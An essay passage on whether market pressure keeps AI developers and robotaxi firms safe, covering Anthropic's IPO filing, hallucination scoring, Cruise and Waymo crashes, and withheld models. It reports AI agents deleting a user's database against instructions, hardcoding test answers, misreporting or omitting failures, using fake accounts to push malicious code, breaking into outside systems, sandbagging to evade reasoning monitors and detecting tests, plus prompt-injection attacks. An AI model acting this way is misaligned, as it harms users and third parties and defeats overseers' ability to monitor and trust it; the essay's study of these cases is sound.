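Anthropic lists models that "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" among the risks to its business (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). It adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If the developer is losing the ability to detect misalignment, its customers could hardly detect it themselves.

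Anthropic has also lost a customer over its safety limits. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company is fighting the designation in court, and warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts. It also told investors that its views on safety could provoke "political backlash", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

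Revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute began, so private customers did not punish the company for refusing, though it is unclear whether any rewarded it. But the country's biggest single buyer wanted fewer restrictions, a case not covered by LeCun's remark that people will not want dangerous machines.

Enforcing the rules also conflicts with Anthropic's incentive to earn revenue, because every offender it removes is a paying customer. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Some outside experts think much of this revenue came from distillation, in which a rival queries a model an enormous number of times to train its own.

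Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. If that is right, Anthropic's lawyers and bankers did not expect investors to see safety spending as a source of profit.

### Invented facts

Commercial pressure on AI developers is easiest to see in hallucinations, the confident false statements that embarrassed Deloitte. Anthropic still lists fabricated outputs among its business risks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explained why the problem had persisted. A model cannot work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns in its training text. They showed that if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model with no further training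 should get at least about a fifth of such questions wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the standard tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure would average 0.3 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so it always does better on these tests by guessing.

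Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a mistake costs three points. The model that is 30% sure now expects to lose 1.8 points by guessing and does better to say that it doesn't know.

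OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5's small reasoning model declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model ranks first by correct answers, but adding a point for each correct answer and subtracting one for each mistake would give it −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

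A business that chooses its supplier from public rankings therefore rewards guessing, while one that tests models on its own documents will find the errors. Buyers who rely on rankings may explain why hallucination could get worse in a competitive market. On OpenAI's test of questions about people, o3 invented facts 33% of the time when it came out in April 2025, against 16% for its predecessor o1. Four months later, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5 that the new reasoning model's factual claims contained errors 65% less often than o3's. No regulator had asked for this improvement, but customers had already paid for a model that hallucinated more than its predecessor.

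### Agents that overreach or misreport

A coding agent edits files and runs commands, so its mistakes can destroy a customer's work. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing, and then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. After Lemkin posted the story, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and within days the company began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones. LeCun expects almost exactly this sequence of a visible fault, an angry customer and a fast repair.

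Faults in a model's behavior take longer to fix. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes passed a programmer's tests without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. Many programmers complained. In May, Anthropic said that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks prone to them.

Suppliers sometimes learn of a fault from customers because their own tests miss it. On 5 August 2025 an error at Anthropic began sending some requests to servers with the wrong configuration. It affected under 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic began to fix it on 4 September, a month after it started, even though thousands of professionals were checking the output every day. In its account of the episode, the company admitted that its evaluations had missed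 the decline users were reporting.

Misreporting is a more serious fault, since an agent that hides a failure also removes the evidence a customer would act on. GPT-5 improved on o3 both on impossible coding tasks and in real ChatGPT conversations, where OpenAI flagged 4.8% of o3's answers as deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5's. Even at the lower rate, a company that runs thousands of tasks would still get many misleading answers.

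Progress since then has been uneven. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention that an obstacle, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

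OpenAI found this fault itself and published it, which supports the forecast on the Reach test. But it still released the models, though it had held back another, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor alignment results. The repair also applies only to Codex, so a company that builds its own agent on the models would have to know about the problem and write similar instructions. A customer who is never told that a file was missing has little reason to look for the problem.

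### Text that hijacks an agent

An agent that reads emails and web pages may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in them, an attack called prompt injection. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had fixed a flaw that exposed Copilot, its assistant for office software, to this kind of attack. An attacker could have made Copilot leak company data by sending an employee an email, without the employee clicking anything. Security researchers had found the flaw, and Microsoft said it had affected no customers.

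In August 2025, Anthropic began testing a Claude agent that works inside a web browser. It reported that attacks succeeded in 23.6% of 123 test cases without defences and 11.2% with them. Because of the danger, the company first limited the trial to 1,000 subscribers. In November it reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 1% of the time, on a different test with a stronger simulated attacker.

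A 1% success rate is less reassuring if attackers can keep trying. If attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 6 attempts at the August rate and about 69 at the November rate. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely to ever be fully solved.

Customers played little part in these improvements, since few of them would notice an attack, and researchers and the companies' own testers supplied the evidence. The companies may still have had a commercial motive, because one public theft of a client's data could scare off the $2 million accounts. Anthropic limited its product to a small first trial because of a danger that buyers had not complained about.

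### Ability, trust and price

Reliable models may sell well because they do the job better. An agent that calls a nonexistent function produces code that doesn't run, so even companies that cared only about output would pay for a model that avoids this mistake. Trustworthiness also includes what a model does when nobody checks, and there is much less evidence that companies pay for that.

Anthropic's slower third quarter is a partial test of these forecasts. Its revenue growth fell from 144%, and would have been about 52% without $600 million in price reductions, so the reductions explain little of the fall. Mowshowitz blames a period when its models worked less well in practice, with users disliking several versions of Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions seasonal effects and concerns about how long Anthropic keeps the data of customers who use its Fable model. The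 data concerns are about trust, but in Anthropic's conduct rather than the model's.

Customers move to new models quickly. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, calculates that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as each release changes which performs best. Easy switching supports the forecast, but it also makes buyers quicker to forget a model's faults. A buyer annoyed by one model's shortcuts can wait a few months for the next, and the supplier may never lose revenue over them.

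Surveys of business customers need careful reading, because investors in AI companies publish some of the best-known ones. Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders in 2025 and reported that performance mattered more than price when they chose a model. The stake is a reason to give less weight to its estimate that Anthropic led the business market. Its finding about why buyers chose a model is more credible, because an investor in a company known for safety would have gained from reporting that buyers wanted safety.

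Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that after they invested in AI "the value didn't arrive". Bain sells advice on adopting AI, so it has its own interest in the subject. If the finding is right, many businesses bought AI first and measured its value afterwards, which is not how the stricter customer should behave.

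A supplier can also lose business for reasons unrelated to its model's behaviour. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

Low prices lead some companies to use suppliers that their own government distrusts. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that both start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, from the news site The Record, attributes this to the models' low cost, easy customisation and good performance. The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool. Cursor's maker built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company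 Moonshot AI, although it could have kept buying all its models from American suppliers.

The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They evidently don't expect buyers to correct the problem themselves.

These buyers may not be careless. A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, and American hosting firms offer Moonshot's Kimi K3 on servers in the United States without keeping any data. Either option addresses the fear that a Chinese supplier will read the customer's files, but the model could still behave badly in rare situations, for example by writing insecure code, and a trial on ordinary work would probably miss this. A customer who accepts that risk for a lower price is giving little weight to hidden behaviour.

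Business customers give the forecast its best result so far on the Demand test because they pay heavily for work that succeeds, but price and ability seem to matter more to them than trust in what they can't check. Suppliers pass the Correction test for visible faults, which they repaired in days or months. They also largely pass the Sufficiency test, because no court or regulator ordered those repairs. Results on the Reach test are mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic looked for hidden faults and published some of them, but many buyers adopted cheaper models without asking the suppliers to do the same.

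## Robotaxis: Waymo and Cruise

Robotaxi crashes usually happen on public streets, whereas a company that buys a language model may never discover some of its faults. Robotaxis are therefore the AI product most like the turbojets that LeCun cited as evidence that customers refuse dangerous machines. Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, closed its service after mishandling a single crash. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, has meanwhile spread across the United States. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safer companies did better in this industry, but regulators did much of what the default-alignment forecast expects customers to do.

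### The collision of October 2023

Cruise had run driverless cars for passengers in San Francisco since September 2021 and had charged fares since June 2022. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a downtown street against the light and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise wrote in a blog post that the car had misclassified the impact as a side collision.

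The Nissan's driver fled, and early news reports blamed Cruise for the whole accident. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state regulator. The lawyers found that executives had become fixated on correcting the news reports. Cruise showed journalists a video that stopped just before its own car reached the woman. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer posted on an internal channel that the car had dragged her, but the company never told the journalists.

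More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators later that day. None of the staff giving the first briefings mentioned it. They planned to play the full video and answer questions, but poor internet connections probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), some of the staff giving the briefings learned of the dragging only while watching the video with the officials.

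On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere within days. In November it recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the chief executive and other senior managers resigned.

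The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm's conclusion looks lenient given that, in November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

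The episode suggests that concern for reputation does not always keep companies honest. Cruise's executives chose footage that cleared the company of causing the accident and left out unfavorable footage because they cared about its reputation. Families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting have made a similar allegation about its public relations staff.

### General Motors gives up

Cruise went back on the road in 2024 with human safety drivers, but it never resumed its paid driverless service. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. GM cited the time and money needed to expand, and an increasingly competitive market. By then, Waymo was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week.

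GM's reasons were commercial, but they came partly from the suspension, during which Cruise lost more than a year while its main rival grew quickly. Riders had little chance to punish the company, because the service closed about three weeks after the crash and Cruise had kept quiet about the dragging for most of that time. As with Character.AI, funders rather than users finally withdrew their money.

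Uber's self-driving project, which had no paying riders, ended in much the same way. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the state's governor suspended its testing there, and Uber sold the unit in December 2020.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It gave about 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and, according to the Miami Herald, more than half a million by May 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September. In October, Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to its *From the road* (2026).

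Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, its highest monthly total, according to figures from the state's regulator that Hubbard (2026) discusses in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, so the record is better evidence of demand than of profit.

Riders have also paid extra for Waymo. In the spring of 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Some riders may have valued safety, while others probably wanted privacy, a smoother ride or the novelty of an empty driver's seat, but prices alone don't show which of these motives riders had.

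### How much safer are the cars?

Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had been in about 182 crashes that injured anyone, whoever was at fault. That is 82% fewer than the approximately 1,023 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had been in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the approximately 58 for human drivers.

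The table gives injury crashes for the main crash types.

| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
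| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind. An independent study summarised by Smart Cities Dive found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the service operates. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, which leaves out freeways. They then give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, since the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that police never hear about 32% of them. In a peer-reviewed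 journal article, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to Waymo's first 56.7 million miles.

The last adjustment is the easiest to suspect of favoring Waymo, but it has little effect on the comparison. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower.

Other choices are harder to check. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so the comparison is more useful to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis than to a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver. Waymo says that no public data would support a comparison with taxis. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo's cars sometimes drive with no one on board, which must lower its injury figures somewhat, but airbags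 inflate even in an empty car, and crashes that set them off also fell by 82%.

Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over Waymo's entire mileage. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say catastrophic crashes are also too rare to compare, and add that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

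The independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports that companies must file and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

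Waymo's cars crash less in both sets of results, and the IIHS estimate of an 81% fall in injury crashes almost matches Waymo's own. Insurers remain cautious. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that one of their trade groups wants reliable data on claims, including causes and repair costs, before its members change what they charge to insure automated miles. Lower premiums would make safer cars more profitable even if riders didn't notice the difference.

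### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has had trouble with regulators despite its low crash rates. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus. Michigan Public reports that the Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes, including one just after a pupil had crossed in front of the car, while the child was still in the road.

Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), implies that the software had put too much weight on not blocking traffic and too little on staying stopped for the bus. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district counted five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools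 at the start and end of the day until it could guarantee they would obey the law.

NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, before the repair. Customers had little reason to demand a repair, since the danger was to children outside the car, and a passenger might prefer not to wait behind a bus. A school district complained, and pressure came from police citations, the press and a federal agency.

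In April 2026 Waymo found that its cars might drive onto flooded high-speed roads, putting passengers at risk. According to NHTSA (2026), on 20 April the company began restricting where and when the cars could drive, and four days later it decided on a recall, before it had a permanent fix. Reuters (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 cars and that NHTSA was also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January. The company had recalled more than 1,200 cars a year earlier, after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, but neither the recalls nor the investigation visibly slowed its growth.

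### Tesla discloses less

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring each car, and began removing the monitors in January 2026. In July, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*).

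The most detailed outside count is in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* by Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous analyst who is critical of Tesla. Using Tesla's reports to NHTSA, Motorhead found 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September. At least six happened in May and June, so the July claim depends on what Tesla considers notable.

These figures don't fully support the title's verdict. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 4 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or 8 in 2 million. Tesla's robotaxis are therefore worse than human drivers if more than a third of their 24 crashes were serious enough to report to the police. IIHS put that share at 22% for earlier reports from the whole industry, but NHTSA has since stopped requiring companies to report many trivial bumps, so the share is probably higher now. Monthly crashes rose in August and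 September, but mileage seems to have grown about fivefold after July, which would mean the crash rate fell.

Motorhead's complaint about disclosure is stronger. In five crashes, a remote employee was driving the Tesla, and two of the five reports mentioned this only in the written description, not in the field for the driver. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its rival Zoox describes such a crash. American law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and according to IIHS, only Waymo volunteered its mileage during the study period. A company with a good record gains from publishing it, but one with a doubtful record can withhold it, and riders in Austin can choose either.

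### Why safety paid

A rider can hardly judge a robotaxi's safety from experience. Someone who takes a hundred four-mile rides a year would be in a car involved in an injury crash about once in 3,700 years at Waymo's rate, and once in 660 years at the average human rate. For that rider, safety is close to a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. Measuring it requires crash data from many cars.

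Blame is easier to establish for a robotaxi crash than for most harms alleged against chatbots. The cars record their collisions on camera, federal rules require companies to report crashes, and each car belongs to one company, so blame is hard to spread. Blame was still misplaced for a few hours over the Nissan's part in the Cruise crash, until the recordings settled it. Most of what people allege about chatbots happens in private conversations, and the harm may come months later and have several causes.

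Regulators can also withdraw a permit, which has the same effect on a firm as losing customers in the repeat-purchase condition. When the DMV suspended Cruise's permit over a fact the company had not disclosed, Cruise lost all the riders of its driverless cars in California in a day. This risk gives companies a reason to be careful even if their riders never compare crash rates.

The case supports the forecast on the Demand test, because riders have used the service with the best safety record in large numbers and paid extra for it, though perhaps for reasons other than safety. Cruise and Waymo both repaired dangerous faults within weeks or months, as the Correction test requires. The forecast does poorly on the Sufficiency test, because regulators were already involved in the main cases and Cruise lost its permit before riders could abandon it. On the Reach test, commercial pressure extended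 to dangers that riders couldn't see, largely because the law required companies to report their crashes.

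## Faults that customers cannot see

Robotaxi companies must report their crashes, so outsiders can count them. Nobody keeps a similar record of the times a language model deceives a user, goes beyond the task the user authorised, or pursues a goal its developers never intended. The broadest version of the default-alignment forecast is that the profit motive would lead companies to remove these faults too, even from models much more capable than today's.

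### Passing the tests

Business buyers often catch an agent that misreports its work, but a customer who believes the false report is left satisfied. An agent that uses a password without permission may finish the job sooner, while the harm falls on the password's owner. A model with a hidden goal could do excellent work as long as that served the goal. Freedom from such faults is a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot readily tell whether they have received it, even after using the product.

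Rare faults are especially hard to find. The company described above assigns 1,000 jobs a month to an agent and checks one in twenty. If one job in 10,000 has a serious hidden fault, and a check always reveals it, the company has about a 0.5% chance of finding such a fault in any given month. With the costs in the earlier subscription example, a patient firm would have to charge about 95 for honesty to be more profitable than dishonesty, and a firm that fears being overtaken would have to charge more than 800.

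A buyer could rely instead on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, but their value depends on how often a faulty model would pass. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a sound model always passes. If a faulty model would pass one time in ten, a pass cuts the buyer's estimate to about 1%. If a faulty model can recognise tests and would pass nine times in ten, a pass cuts the estimate only to about 9%. Both models have the same clean record, so they can sell at the same price.

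Even professional testers struggle to see some faults in AI models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The reason could be improved training, or the newer models could have detected that they were being tested.

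Anthropic has also had trouble finding faults in its own records, which no customer could search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January, until August, when its staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

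Models can also sell well while becoming harder to check. Developers look for deception partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found this reasoning substantially harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some adversarial tests, the model avoided detection by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI tightened its security and monitoring and released the model in September, and users were impressed.

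### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks unaided. Zeff (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal* report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

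Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when doing so might be unsafe. OpenAI's researchers found both faults before any customer had used the model. Of the cases considered so far, this is the best evidence that a company can care about faults its customers don't notice.

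OpenAI's motive for shelving the model is less clear. Product quality is plausible, since Jain described the model as too unreliable to release safely, and businesses do not want an agent that hides what it did. Liability may have mattered too. OpenAI already faced dozens of lawsuits over harm to users, and in July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also had a reputation to protect before an expected share sale. Jain gave a broader reason, that development should be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

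Employees may also have pushed OpenAI towards caution. Unlike customers, its researchers can see the test results. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in August that more of them would leave if OpenAI did not pause some of its work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Several safety leaders had already left. Skilled researchers are scarce, so the threat of losing them is a kind of commercial pressure, which Aschenbrenner expected in 2023.

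Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI less than the headlines suggested. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month, and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, the week before. OpenAI therefore had new products to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company with an ageing model and a rival well ahead would have found it harder to wait.

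OpenAI's slowdown in August was more expensive. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company says it stopped part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold after discovering that Astra might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. It reports "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

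The repeat-purchase condition cannot explain this spending, because customers had no way to notice the danger. But OpenAI had another selfish reason to act. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A developer is the first user of its strongest models and suffers directly from some of their faults. This partly supports the forecast without relying on customers, but only for harm that falls on the developer, not for harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in OpenAI's tests.

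Competitors can also respond differently to similar dangers. Four days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Either company could be right about its own models, and a buyer has no way to check. By November, OpenAI was saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### Low risk, for now

Anthropic justified not pausing with its *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. The report also acknowledged that it could be wrong, because the models might recognize tests more often than the company believes, and some misalignment might appear only in circumstances that the tests do not cover.

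In October, METR published an assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a customer who had read everything Anthropic published would have been too confident.

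METR describes the review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR says its conclusions were not changed. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more private data. It too judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research.

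METR's reasoning matters more for the forecast than its verdict. Customers pay for capability, as Anthropic's revenue shows, so commercial pressure steadily weakens the main reason METR gave for thinking the models safe. To compensate, that pressure would also have to improve alignment and monitoring at least as quickly. That may happen, but METR's review offers little sign that it had by July 2026.

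On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

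The article does not establish how common these doubts are, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But these employees have seen the models, and the companies did not dismiss the concern in their replies. Aschenbrenner expected a solution to alignment to be very valuable in such a situation, because companies could not sell their best models without one.

That argument has a gap, because a company can profit from a model without selling it. A strong model can write code and do research for its developer, and Axios found that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An internal model has no outside customers, so the pressure that the forecast relies on would be absent for the most capable systems.

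### Asking for limits

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call.

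Amodei gave details in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law requiring the leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block dangerous training runs. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

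On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The proposal does not specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

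The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of *p*ᵢ at each of *N* positions, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one half has a perplexity of 2. A limit on perplexity has the same weakness as a reward based on a proxy. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can add abilities that perplexity does not capture.

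These requests are hard to reconcile with the strong forecast. OpenAI argues that cautious developers need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and says that another pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". In *People must remain in control of the future*, it credits competition with driving progress and giving people choice, but it has also asked governments for interventions that "shift incentives". These requests, like its call for industry-wide rules after the states sued, imply that customers won't reward a company for being careful when its competitors are not.

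Under the repeat-purchase condition, a shared limit might help if customers sometimes notice faults. A firm that no longer fears being overtaken can be more patient, so a much lower price is enough to make honesty profitable. But if customers can never notice a fault, no price is high enough, so a slower race would still need inspectors.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, explained Amodei's plan less generously, calling it "regulatory capture". On this view, large companies want rules because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot. Risk assessments and outside tests have fixed costs, which are a smaller burden for a company with billions in revenue. An agreed limit on capability would also protect today's leading companies from a newcomer with a better method.

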